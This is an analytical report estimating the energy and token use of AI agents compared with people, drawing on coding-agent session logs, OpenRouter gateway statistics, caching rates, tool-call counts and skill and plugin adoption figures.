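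The two energy figures per million tokens provide little independent confirmation of each other. Both rest on similar coefficients, as the previous section showed. Hausfather tried two methods besides Watershed's factors, but one was Couch's own and the other also inferred energy from prices. Couch's figure is higher partly because his coefficients are higher, and probably also because less of his median session came from the cache.

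Couch's sessions used 1,300 watt-hours on his median day, about 32 times as much as his median session. He programs for a few hours a day, so a few long sessions probably account for most of that energy. Zhu and colleagues found that spending was similarly uneven. The median session in their logs would have cost $0.61 at list prices and the mean session $9.70, because one session in a hundred cost $178 or more. Multiplying the median session by the number of sessions would therefore give a total about 16 times too low.

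Energy use also varies a lot from day to day. Hausfather averaged 3.0 kilowatt-hours a day, but he used about 11 on his heaviest day, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geospatial analysis.

### Calls that no typed prompt started

If each typed prompt leads to *k* model calls on average, the prompts directly start one call in *k*, and the share they don't start is

1 − 1/*k*.

The share is 80 percent at five calls per prompt, 90 percent at ten and 95 percent at twenty. From about ten calls per prompt, even a large error in *k* hardly changes the result.

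Larger samples give similar values. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the average session had 8.9 calls that followed a user's message and 73.6 that followed a tool result, so 89 percent of calls followed a tool result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. The average was about five in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task and twelve in expert sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. These contain 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about nine tool calls per prompt.

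A model can request several tools in one call, and Zhu and colleagues counted 1.2 tool calls per model call. Dividing by that ratio converts Anthropic's ten actions per prompt to about eight model calls, and the SWE-chat figure to about seven.

Coding may be a special case, so evidence from other kinds of work is useful. Arya, Bari and colleagues examined records of Microsoft's M365 office products in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026). Deep Research is an agent that answers a request through a long series of searches and model calls. Enterprise Chat also uses tools, but its loops are much shorter.

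| Sample | Model calls per prompt | Share no prompt directly started |
|---|---|---|
| Couch, median session | 4.8 | 79% |
| Hausfather | 12.3 | 92% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 9.3 | 89% |
| Anthropic, converted from actions | About 8 | About 88% |
| Baumann and colleagues, converted from tool calls | About 7 | About 86% |
| Arya and colleagues, Deep Research | 9.4 | 89% |
| Arya and colleagues, Enterprise Chat | 2.5 | 60% |

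A share of 80 to 90 percent looks well founded for coding and research agents, but it doesn't apply to AI use as a whole. Enterprise Chat handled 104 million model calls in one day, while Deep Research handled 17 million in eight days. The average share across the two products, weighted by traffic, is about 60 percent.

A few calls are hard to classify. When a user types a message while the agent is still working, the software delivers it with the next tool result, and Zhu and colleagues put the call that follows in the tool group. Agent software also makes some calls that follow neither a prompt nor a tool result. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found such auxiliary calls in a day of production traffic that included 35,037 coding-agent sessions. Subtracting prompts from model calls, as in Hausfather's case, counts them all as the agent's.

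A person may still have been watching when the share is high, because Claude Code's default settings ask the user to approve each action, and a click on "approve" isn't a typed prompt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Users had therefore approved many of the calls in the middle count a moment earlier.

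### Why a share of calls is not a share of energy

Model calls differ greatly in size. In Arya and colleagues' records, the median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call. Calls also differ in energy use per token, which a count of calls does not reflect. Hausfather estimates, again from prices, that a small model uses perhaps five to seven times less energy per token than a frontier model.

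The largest systematic difference comes from the cache. A tool usually returns its result within seconds, while a person may take time to read the answer, think about it or step away. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues studied, some caches had expired after a five-minute gap and almost all had expired after an hour. Once the cache has expired, the provider has to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. Calls that followed a user's message made up only about a tenth of all calls, but they accounted for 1.13 billion of the 2.27 billion input tokens that missed the cache. Of those 1.13 billion, 2.8 percent were new text.

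These counts allow a rough energy split if we assume that both kinds of call generate the same amount of output on average. With Couch's coefficients, the calls that followed a user's message used about 23 percent of the energy. With the coefficients that Cho and colleagues measured on a 27-billion-parameter model, they used about 14 percent, because those coefficients weight output more heavily and cache misses less. Calls that followed a tool result made up about 90 percent of all calls but used 77 to 86 percent of the energy.

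The middle count goes by the immediate trigger, so it attributes the reprocessing after lunch to the user who comes back to the keyboard, even though most of the reprocessed text is material that the agent collected in the morning. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping every cache alive through such pauses would cut uncached input by at most 46 percent and cost by at most 13 percent.

### Energy per dollar

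Couch's typical day costs $15 to $20 at list prices. Dividing his 1,300 watt-hours by the midpoint gives

1,300 Wh ÷ $17.50 ≈ 74 Wh per dollar.

Couch's page gives 75.5, and rounding in the inputs could explain a gap that small. The two ends of his price range would give 65 and 87.

This number could convert spending into energy wherever token counts are missing, which would make it very handy. Unfortunately it contains almost no information from the logs. Because Couch scaled his coefficients from prices, each of them equals about 78 watt-hours per dollar for Opus 4.5, the model he mostly used:

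- fresh input: 390 Wh ÷ $5 = 78
- cache reads: 39 Wh ÷ $0.50 = 78
- output: 1,950 Wh ÷ $25 = 78

Any user of that model would get about the same answer, whatever their mix of tokens. Applying his coefficients to the logs from Zhu and colleagues gives about 3,400 kilowatt-hours for $40,400 of use, or 85 watt-hours per dollar. This rate is slightly higher because some of the work went to cheaper models.

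The figure depends on which of Epoch AI's estimates Couch started from. Starting from the estimate for the 10,000-token case would have given about 40 watt-hours per dollar. The only outside check on the figure is the comparison with Anthropic's data centre capacity in the previous section. A conversion from dollars to energy should therefore carry the same wide uncertainty as the coefficients, and needs updating whenever a provider changes its prices.

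### How typical these users are

Couch describes himself as probably an "extreme power user", and Hausfather places software engineers and data analysts like himself "pretty far down the tail of the usage distribution". The cost of their usage supports these descriptions. The 43 developers in the TraceLab logs used about $940 worth of tokens each at list prices over roughly eight months, though some may have contributed logs for only part of that time. Couch used $480 worth in one month, and Hausfather's eight weeks of usage would have cost about $2,300 at the average price in the TraceLab logs, about $0.73 per million tokens.

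Couch and Hausfather stand out for how much they use agents, but their individual sessions look ordinary. Couch's median session had fewer than four tool results per prompt, below Anthropic's averages of ten actions for all users and five for novices. Hausfather's twelve calls per prompt are close to what Anthropic found for experts. His 229,000 tokens per call are high, but the Claude Code calls in Zhu and colleagues' data averaged about 203,000.

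Session logs can be checked against benchmark runs, which don't depend on any user's working habits. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had an agent attempt each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-Bench Verified four times with each of eight models. A task took on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single-round coding puzzle. In the paper's breakdown for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest item in every phase of the work, in both tokens and dollars. The heavy rereading in Hausfather's logs is therefore a normal result of the agent loop, not a peculiarity of his projects.

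In the same experiment, the description of a job was a poor predictor of how many tokens an agent would use. When the same model worked on the same bug four times, the run with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run with the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Human judgements of difficulty helped only a little. Of the tasks that experts thought would take a developer under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

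Benchmark runs have no human turns after the first instruction. In the run that Bai and colleagues describe in detail, the agent went through 31 rounds, so the initial prompt directly started only 3 percent of the calls. There were also no human pauses, so the cache had little time to expire. Real sessions include more interruptions. Anthropic found that the median turn among Claude Code's interactive users, measured from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Baumann and colleagues report a median of about 20 seconds for Claude Code, and 55 minutes at the 99.9th percentile.

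Agents can start a high share of calls even when most turns are short. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the median request took 38 seconds and had only one call that followed a tool result, while the means were 4.3 minutes and 7.8 such calls. Most exchanges with a coding agent are thus not much longer than a chat, and a minority of long ones account for most of the calls.

The length of a turn is a poor measure of how much computing it uses. Anthropic notes that a faster model, or several sub-agents working in parallel, can shorten a turn without reducing the work. Opus 4.6, for example, has a setting that generates output 2.5 times as fast as usual.

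All the samples of coding sessions leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic's larger study describes as "a substantial share of activity". When a script or timer starts an agent, there may be no typed prompt, and the share of calls not started by a typed prompt approaches 100 percent. The 80 to 90 percent from interactive sessions is therefore probably too low for coding agents as a whole.

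The logs of two heavy users are decent evidence for the number of calls per prompt, the proportion of cache reads and the mix of token types within a session, and larger samples broadly agree with them. But two heavy users are very weak evidence about the average user. Couch's coefficients put the electricity use of developers in the TraceLab logs at about 0.3 kilowatt-hours each per day, compared with 1.3 for Couch and 3.0 for Hausfather. If ten million people used coding agents, a number invented for this example, those figures would imply 3, 13 and 30 gigawatt-hours a day.

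## Gateway traffic: agents compared with people

Gateway records contain much less detail about each request than session logs do, but session logs cover only a small number of users, while gateway records cover everyone who sends traffic through the gateway, including occasional users. OpenRouter, the gateway behind the 2025 study *State of AI*, now publishes a running comparison of agents and people. By its count, agents and people used equal numbers of tokens on 6 February 2026, and by late September agents used seven times as many. The agents' lead is much smaller when tokens are weighted by cost.

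### How OpenRouter sorts its traffic

OpenRouter classifies API keys, not individual requests, as agentic, human or mixed. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account. According to *Cache is Crucial* (2026), a newsletter by OpenRouter's head of insights, Peter Walker, the company labels every key each month based on how often its requests call tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026) quotes OpenRouter's fuller description of the method, a "7-signal weighted composite score".

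A score of this kind has the general form

*S* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>7</sub>*s*<sub>7</sub>,

where each *s* is a signal and each *w* its weight. Presumably a high *S* makes a key agentic, a low one makes it human, and anything in between is mixed. OpenRouter hasn't published the weights or the cut-offs, so nobody outside the company can test how much the totals would change if the cut-offs moved.

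OpenRouter puts all of a key's tokens for the month into one class. Suppose a developer uses one key for a chat program and a coding agent, and the agent accounts for 80 million of its 100 million tokens. If OpenRouter labels the key agentic, it counts 20 million chat tokens as agent use. If it labels the key mixed, it leaves 80 million agent tokens out of the agents' total. Errors like these would roughly cancel out across many small keys, but a few very large keys could shift the result. A company may also serve thousands of customers through a single key. If its product is a chatbot, people write all the requests, but they arrive in quick succession, as an agent's do.

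Some automated work fits none of the three classes. Isshiki (一色), in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超* (2026), describes his own program, which collects news every day and has a model translate the titles of English papers into Japanese. Nobody types a prompt, but the program follows fixed steps and the model chooses no actions, so it isn't an agent. OpenRouter still has to use its score to place such a program's key in one of the classes, and a large batch job that sends thousands of requests a minute could easily look agentic.

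The agentic class comes closest to the broad count because it includes calls that answer a person directly. The middle count would be somewhat lower. In coding agents' session logs, 80 to 90 percent of calls had no typed prompt directly before them. The gateway's series can't isolate the narrow count because it doesn't separate a sub-agent's tokens from its parent's.

### From equal use to seven to one

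The figures the press repeated most often come from a chart of 10 August 2026, which shows 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people. Since 6 February, when the two were level, agent traffic had grown 14-fold and human traffic 2.8-fold. Dividing by those factors gives about 0.51 trillion tokens for each on 6 February. Tom's Hardware calculated that the mixed class grew 4.7-fold over the same period, and noted that agent traffic grew unevenly, with dips in April and July.

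These totals are daily, though some reports call them weekly. The chart's label is "7-day average token usage", and an average over seven days is a daily rate. Isshiki calculated from OpenRouter's public data that the gateway handled about 115 trillion tokens in the week of 31 August. If the 8.7 trillion for agents and people together on 10 August were a weekly total, traffic would have had to grow roughly 13-fold in three weeks, or somewhat less allowing for the mixed class. The February figures also fit only a daily rate. In December 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenRouter, wrote in *The State of AI* that the gateway was already processing more than a trillion tokens every day.

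Newer figures continue the series. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (Walker, 2026) puts weekly traffic in late September at 164 trillion tokens for the whole gateway, about 131 trillion for agents and 18 trillion for people. *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 790 trillion tokens for October. The table converts all figures to trillions of tokens a day.

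| Period (2026) | Agentic keys | Human keys | Whole gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | 0.5 | 0.5 | Over 1.0 |
| 10 August | 7.3 | 1.4 | About 10 (August) |
| Late September | 18.7 | 2.6 | 23.4 |
| October | 19.4 | – | 25.5 |

Agentic traffic thus grew about 37-fold between early February and late September, while human traffic grew fivefold. The agents' share of all tokens then seems to have fallen from 80 percent in late September to 76 percent in October. The fall may be real, but it may also reflect a difference in how resellers are counted, since OpenRouter leaves them out of its newsletter charts and may include them in the monthly total. The monthly relabelling of keys could also move a few points of share from one class to another even if customers did nothing differently.

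The trend before 2026 is less clear. OpenRouter handled about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025, according to Walker, and 4.9 trillion in the week of 8 September that year, according to Isshiki. Aubakirova and colleagues studied more than 100 trillion tokens and found signs that the work was changing. According to the summary in HackerNoon's *Beyond the Hype*, models trained to reason step by step went from a negligible share of usage at the start of 2025 to more than half. The average prompt had grown nearly fourfold since early 2024, mainly because of programming, where prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. Aubakirova and colleagues concluded that agents would soon account for most inference, if they didn't already.

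OpenRouter's key labels suggest that this hadn't yet happened on its own gateway. EconoTimes reports that agentic keys carried only 8 percent of tokens in October 2025. Reasoning models and long prompts are evidently poor substitutes for counting agent traffic directly, since a person can paste a whole program into a chat window and ask a reasoning model about it. The 8 percent may also be too low, because a developer who sent a coding assistant a new message every minute or two may have produced a pattern that scored as mixed. The size of the mixed class in 2025 isn't public.

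If 8 percent is roughly right, agents used about 0.06 trillion tokens a day in the autumn of 2025, and their traffic had grown eight- or ninefold by February, when it equaled people's.

### The agents' share by tokens and by cost

The agents' share of tokens depends moderately on how the mixed class is counted. In late September, agentic and human keys together accounted for 149 of the 164 trillion tokens a week. If the other 15 trillion were all mixed, the agents' share was 88 percent excluding the mixed class, 80 percent counting all of it as human, and 89 percent counting all of it as agentic.

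Tokens exaggerate the agents' part of the bill, because most of theirs are cheap. OpenRouter's newsletter works through an example at the prices of Claude Sonnet 5, which costs $2 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.20 per million cached and $10 per million of output. About 87 percent of agentic tokens are cached, 12 percent are fresh and 1 percent are output, so a million of them cost

0.87 × $0.20 + 0.12 × $2 + 0.01 × $10 ≈ $0.51.

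The example leaves out the surcharge some providers add for writing text to the cache. Without caching, the same million tokens would cost $2.08.

People's tokens have a very different mix, with about 12 percent output and a majority of fresh input. OpenRouter doesn't give the exact division, but 55 percent fresh input and 33 percent cached input would fit its description. A million tokens would then cost about $2.37, which is 4.6 times as much as a million agentic tokens at the same rates.

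The next table gives the agents' share on both measures. The August figures are based on an assumed total of 10 trillion tokens a day and an assumed agentic mix of 85 percent cached, 14 percent fresh and 1 percent output tokens. In the cost rows, the mixed class is priced at the same rate as the class it is counted with.

| Agents' share | Mixed left out | Mixed counted as human | Mixed counted as agentic |
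|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, 10 August | 84% | 73% | 86% |
| Tokens, late September | 88% | 80% | 89% |
| Cost, 10 August | 55% | 39% | 59% |
| Cost, late September | 61% | 46% | 64% |

Agents probably account for a little over half of the cost, compared with more than four fifths of the tokens. The figures in the middle column are probably too low, because some of the traffic on mixed keys must be agent traffic with a lot of cached text.

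All the cost rows assume that agents and people use equally expensive models, which is doubtful. Customers paid an average of $0.14 per million tokens in late September, according to Walker, while the same traffic would have cost $0.72 to $0.89 per million at Sonnet 5's prices. Most tokens therefore go to much cheaper models. With the mixed class left out, agents' share of cost in late September would be 44 percent if their models were half the price of those people use, and 76 percent if they were twice the price. The evidence on which group uses cheaper models is mixed. Walker lists agent steps among the work that has moved to cheap open models, but Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 52 percent of the tokens on open models in their data went to role-play and storytelling, which is mostly people chatting.

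Cost shares also shift when providers change their prices. A cache read costs a twentieth of the fresh-input price on Claude Opus 5.5, compared with a tenth on Sonnet 5. Using the Opus 5.5 ratio lowers the agents' share from 61 to 57 percent.

Converting to energy widens the range. Couch's energy coefficients have the same proportions as Sonnet 5's prices, so they give the same 61 percent. The coefficients that Cho and colleagues measured on a 27-billion-parameter model put much more weight on output. With those, the agents' share falls to 40 percent, because people's keys produce about 2.2 trillion output tokens a week, compared with 1.3 trillion for agents' keys. Those coefficients probably overweight output, which would make 40 percent a low estimate. OpenRouter also rounds the agents' output share to "around 1%", and if it were 1.5 percent, the 40 percent estimate would rise to 49 percent.

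### Why the cached share is sometimes 70 percent and sometimes 85

Reports on the August data give different figures for the share of the agents' traffic that comes from the cache. Assodigitale's *OpenRouter* (2026), an Italian account of Walker's figures, puts it at almost 70 percent. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026) puts it at more than 85 percent, citing an a16z newsletter of 21 August that used the same OpenRouter data.

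A different denominator can't explain the gap. One source might report cached tokens as a share of all tokens and the other as a share of input tokens only, but output is about 1 percent of the total, so that would change 85 percent to 86.

A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different periods. According to OpenRouter's newsletter, the cached share was close to 60 percent in January and just under 90 percent in September. A simple average of the weekly shares from February to August would be somewhere in the 70s, as would a reading from the spring, while the latest weeks in August would give about 85 percent. Neither account states which period its figure covers, so this remains a guess. The higher figure is better for August because it fits the September value. Using 70 percent instead would raise the agents' share of cost on 10 August from 55 to 64 percent, since more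 of their tokens would be fresh input at full price.

In January the median provider on OpenRouter served 44 percent of agents' input from its cache, and only 2 of 35 providers exceeded 90 percent. By September the median was 85 percent and 11 of 54 providers exceeded 90 percent, with DeepSeek highest at around 96. OpenRouter credits the rise partly to its own routing algorithm, the companies that make the models and the providers that run them. Because more input came from caches, computing grew more slowly than the token count. Agents' token count rose 37-fold between early February and late September. If the share that was fresh input or output fell from 40 percent to 13 percent over that period, the number of tokens that chips had to compute rose about 12-fold.

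The gateway's agents still read a smaller share of their tokens from cache than the coding agents in the session logs, which read about 96 percent. With Couch's coefficients, the gateway's mix takes about 100 watt-hours per million tokens, compared with 59 for a mix with 96 percent cache reads. Those figures would apply to a frontier model, but much of the gateway's traffic goes to smaller models.

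### The agents behind the traffic

OpenRouter also ranks the public applications that send it the most tokens, but only those that opt into tracking, so private company software is missing. In the spring of 2026, two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, competed for first place. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people use through their messaging apps to run commands, browse the web and send emails. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, runs continuously, keeps a memory between sessions and writes its own skills. It also has built-in scheduled jobs and sub-agents, so some of its traffic belongs in the narrow count, though the ranking doesn't show how much.

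Hermes Agent overtook OpenClaw on 10 May, using 224 billion tokens to OpenClaw's 186 billion, according to Robo Rhythms' *Hermes Agent Just Took OpenClaw's OpenRouter Top Spot* (2026). Smith's *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use* (2026) reports that by 26 May Hermes Agent had reached 629 billion a day and OpenClaw had fallen to 154 billion. Isshiki cites OpenRouter's figure of 25 trillion tokens a week for the whole gateway in May, or about 3.6 trillion a day, so these two agents made up about a fifth of all traffic.

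Some larger totals published for the same agents probably cover about a month rather than a day. Robo Rhythms describes OpenClaw's 9.17 trillion tokens as an all-time figure, but Smith gives 6.25 trillion sixteen days later, and an all-time total can't fall, so the number must cover a moving window. If that window is 30 days, Smith's figure works out to 208 billion tokens a day, close to OpenClaw's daily figures in May. A copy of OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* from late August, hosted on another site, shows Hermes Agent first with 46.9 trillion tokens and Claude Code second. If the window is still a month, Hermes Agent was using about 1.6 trillion tokens a day, roughly a sixth of the gateway's August traffic.

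Dedicated coding agents use fewer tokens on this gateway than one might expect. OpenRouter's undated tables by category list Hermes Agent at 1.75 trillion tokens, the open-source coding agent Kilo Code at 762 billion and OpenClaw at 488 billion. Claude Code and Codex surely use far more tokens than the ranking shows, because it excludes users who connect directly to Anthropic or OpenAI.

A high rank by tokens doesn't show how many people use an agent or how much it gets done. An agent that wastes tokens ranks higher, and it also raises agents' share of the gateway's total. DeepLearning.AI's *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* (2026) mentions complaints that Hermes Agent uses more tokens than OpenClaw for comparable work.

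### How far the gateway resembles the market

OpenRouter carries roughly 1 percent of the world's AI inference, according to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* (2026), which draws on an interview with OpenRouter's chief operating officer. A random sample of that size would be ample, but OpenRouter's customers chose to use it, and they differ from other AI users in at least three ways that affect the agents' share of traffic.

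Much of the gateway's traffic goes to inexpensive models. Open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, accounted for about a third of tokens in late 2025, in the data of Aubakirova and colleagues, and about 60 percent by September 2026. Walker puts these models at only 26 percent of spending, so a token on a closed model costs about four times as much on average. In Isshiki's list of the ten most used models for the week to 6 September, eight came from Chinese companies and two were free. A new free model can raise the gateway's total traffic, and a user who pays nothing for tokens has little reason to stop an agent that runs all night. Ox Alpha, a free model from an undisclosed developer, reportedly reached 17.5 trillion tokens a week within days of its release in late August, equal to 15 percent of the gateway's traffic in the week of 31 August.

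Assodigitale adds that open models tend to use more tokens than those of OpenAI or Anthropic. The gateway's token totals are therefore a poor guide to other providers' totals. This difference should distort the ratio of agents to people less, because both use the same models.

Growth on the gateway is also unusual. Its weekly total rose about 33-fold between early September 2025 and late September 2026. Among existing customers, Walker reports that tokens grew 18-fold for startups built around AI that had spent at least $100 in September 2025, and 5.1-fold for large organisations. Much of the total growth must therefore have come from other customers, many of them presumably new. It would be a mistake to apply the gateway's 37-fold rise in agent traffic to the rest of the industry, where most customers were already established.

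The greatest difference is that the gateway leaves out the main consumer chat applications, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app, where most people talk to a model. It sells access to developers, more than five million of them by a16z's count in late 2025, and those applications don't send their traffic through it. Leaving them out inflates the agents' share, possibly by a lot. Suppose that chat applications carried as many tokens as all the traffic that resembles OpenRouter's, and that agents produced 10 percent of the tokens in the chat applications and 80 percent in the other traffic. The agents' combined share would be 45 percent. Both the equal sizes and the 10 percent are invented, and they affect the answer more than anything in OpenRouter's classification.

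Leaving out Claude Code and Codex subscribers biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Their sessions consist almost entirely of agent traffic, and some of them use billions of tokens in a couple of months, as Hausfather did. We can't tell from the gateway's data which omission is larger. The 80 percent is a fair estimate for developers who buy tokens from a range of providers, but applying it to all AI inference would require separate evidence on chat and on the AI companies' own agents.

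The publishers of these figures also have a financial interest in them. OpenRouter earns more when traffic grows, and a16z, an investor in OpenRouter, co-wrote the 2025 study and publicised the August chart. *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026) says the payments company Stripe acquired OpenRouter for a reported $7.5 billion, and news of the deal came out in the same month as the chart. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but the many news reports that repeat the numbers don't confirm them, because all of them rely on the same data from one company. Outsiders can check the gateway's total traffic against its public rankings, as Isshiki did, but they can't check the split between agents and people.

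## Counts of tool calls, skills, plugins and sub-agents

Tool calls can be counted directly because the model's response contains them, whereas OpenRouter needs a score to decide which of its traffic comes from agents. AI companies also publish figures on how many people use skills and plugins, and on how many sub-agents a query starts. Converting any of these counts into an amount of computing is much harder.

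### What a tool call shows

When a response ends in a tool call, the model rather than a person normally triggers the next model call, and the middle count depends on identifying these cases.

A count of tool calls doesn't measure how much computing they start. In the ticket-sorter example, one tool call opened a file, another launched a sub-agent that used 105,000 tokens, and a third started an hour of training. The model calls that follow tool calls also differ in size. Hausfather's model calls averaged about nine times as many tokens as those in Couch's median session, so the same number of tool calls could involve about nine times as many tokens.

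SaaStr reports tool-use rates from Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, for one unnamed family of frontier models. About 55 percent of requests offered the model tools, the model used them in 83 percent of those requests, and 46 percent of all responses ended in a tool call. The last figure is the product of the other two (0.55 × 0.83 ≈ 0.46), so it isn't separate evidence. Clark put OpenRouter's traffic at about 28 trillion tokens a week, which suggests the rates date from around May or June 2026.

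These rates imply a number of model calls per message. If a fraction *f* of responses end in a tool call, and each of those leads to one more model call, then a message leads on average to

1/(1 − *f*)

model calls. With *f* = 0.46 that is 1.9 calls. Among requests that offer tools, *f* is 0.83 and the result is 5.9 calls, within the range of 4.8 to 12.3 from the coding and research agents in the session logs. Requests with tools thus look much like agent sessions, and plain requests pull the average down. The 46 percent is also compatible with agents' share of about 80 percent of the gateway's tokens, since agents' calls carry more text.

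Not every tool call leads to another model call. Developers sometimes use tool calls only to make the model return data in a fixed format. Other tool calls fail because the model invents a tool's name or garbles the parameters, and the agent may then make another call to try again. Clark tested 213 tool calls with an open model and found such errors with one provider but none with another serving the same model.

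### Why shares of requests and shares of tokens differ

OpenRouter's 46 percent is a share of responses. The share of tokens differs from it whenever one kind of response is longer than the other. If responses with a tool call are on average *r* times as long as the rest, their share of output tokens is

*f* × *r* / (*f* × *r* + 1 − *f*).

With *f* = 0.46, that share would be 30 percent if responses with a tool call were half as long as the others, and 63 percent if they were twice as long. Either length is plausible. Many tool calls consist of a function name and a file path, while an answer to a person may be several paragraphs long. But a tool call that creates a file contains the whole file, and any reasoning before the call also counts as output.

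An agent's output is also smaller than its input. Responses with tool calls tend to come in the middle of a session, when the model has a lot of earlier text to process again. If they had five times as much input as other responses (an invented ratio), they would account for about 81 percent of input tokens. The same tool calls could then make up 30 percent of one token total and 81 percent of another.

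The rates also come from a vendor's own data, and outsiders can't check them against the underlying records. They cover only one model family, and other companies' models may show a different pattern.

### The 97 percent figure for automation

Discussions of agents' share of AI use sometimes cite a much higher number. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that 97 percent of tasks showed mainly automated use among customers of Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. The figure was 47 percent on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat application.

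The 97 percent is a share of task types, not of requests or tokens. The team sampled a million API transcripts from August 2025 and matched each to a task in O*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do in their jobs. They classed a use as *automation* if the customer handed over a task with little back-and-forth, or only fed results back to the model. They classed learning, joint revision and checking one's own work as *augmentation*. The 97 percent includes every task type whose transcripts showed more automation than augmentation, even by a small margin.

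That figure gives every task type the same weight, however rarely customers use it. The least used 80 percent of task types made up only 10.5 percent of API use. The share of transcripts, which is more relevant to an estimate of computing, was 77 percent for automation and 12 percent for augmentation. Even that share is a poor guide to token use, because output for task types at the 90th percentile of length was more than four times as long as at the 10th.

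Automation in this sense also doesn't require an agent. Isshiki's title-translating program would count, for example. The 77 percent includes such programs as well as the steps of real agents, so it can't be used as the agents' share, and the 97 percent is even less suitable.

### Which fields agents' tool calls serve

In its 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half. Customer service, sales, finance and every other field each made up a few percent at most.

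Anthropic can't reliably link one customer's API requests into sessions, so it sampled individual tool calls. Anthropic acknowledges in the study that this gives extra weight to long jobs, such as repeated edits to a program. That would skew a count of how many agents work in each field. The weighting is closer to right for estimating computing because long jobs use more of it, although tool calls still differ in size.

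The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and agent use has since grown faster outside software development than within it. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that weekly business users of Codex grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales after February 2026, compared with fivefold in engineering. It doesn't give starting numbers, so legal work could still have far fewer users than engineering. At those rates, a company with 100 engineers and one lawyer on Codex in February would now have 500 engineers and 108 lawyers using it. In the same data, coding and the operation of computer systems and agents still made up nearly three quarters of messages to OpenAI's agents.

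Most of the evidence on calls per prompt and cached text comes from coding. Applying it to all agents means extrapolating to tool calls outside coding, which are perhaps half of the total.

Anthropic's sample contains some work that belongs in the narrow count. The groups of tool calls that Claude rated most autonomous included routine checks on whether a system was still running and automatic meeting reminders, which look like scheduled jobs. Anthropic doesn't report their volume. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of all tool calls. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none.

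### How many people use skills and plugins

Among OpenAI's business customers, 19 percent of weekly active users at "frontier" firms use skills, compared with 3 percent at typical firms, according to the company's *From assistance to execution* (2026). For plugins, the shares are 21 and 9 percent. Among OpenAI's own employees, 95 percent use plugins every week.

OpenAI ranks firms each month by output tokens per active user. It calls the top 10 percent frontier firms and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles typical firms. In June 2026, frontier firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per user as typical firms. We can't conclude from this comparison that skills and plugins raise token use, because OpenAI grouped the firms by token use. People who use AI heavily probably also try more of its features.

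Turning a share of users into computing would require two more numbers:

weekly tokens = active users × share using skills × uses per person × tokens per use.

OpenAI publishes the share of active users who use skills, but not how often they use them. Suppose that each use adds 32,000 tokens to a session. In a frontier firm with 1,000 active users, 190 use skills. They would add about 6 million tokens a week if each used a skill once, and 608 million if each did so 100 times. A typical firm of the same size has only 30 such users, but at 100 uses each they would add 96 million tokens, about 16 times as many as the frontier firm's users at one use each. The published shares are compatible with all of these cases.

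The plugin and skill shares can't be added either, since a plugin may contain skills and the same person may use both. OpenAI's measure of token use also leaves out the text of skills, because it counts only output and that text enters the model as input.

### The tokens each mechanism adds

SaaStr lists tool definitions and skill descriptions among the things that make an agent's context large, but gives no token counts. Their effect can be calculated from assumed sizes. If a text of *T* tokens stays in a session for *n* model calls, the model processes it once as fresh input and rereads it from the cache *n* − 1 times, which adds *n* × *T* tokens in total.

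The table applies this to the ten-call session described at the beginning, assuming that tool definitions make up 10,000 of the 20,000 tokens in its opening prompt. The 4,000-token skill is present from the third call on. The two energy columns use Couch's coefficients and those Cho and colleagues measured on a 27-billion-parameter model.

| Addition | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Couch (Wh) | Cho and colleagues, GPU only (Wh) |
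|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0 | 7.4 | 0.15 |
| Skill text | 4,000 | 28,000 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| Sub-agent with five calls | 30,000 | 70,000 | 5,000 | 24.2 | 5.2 |

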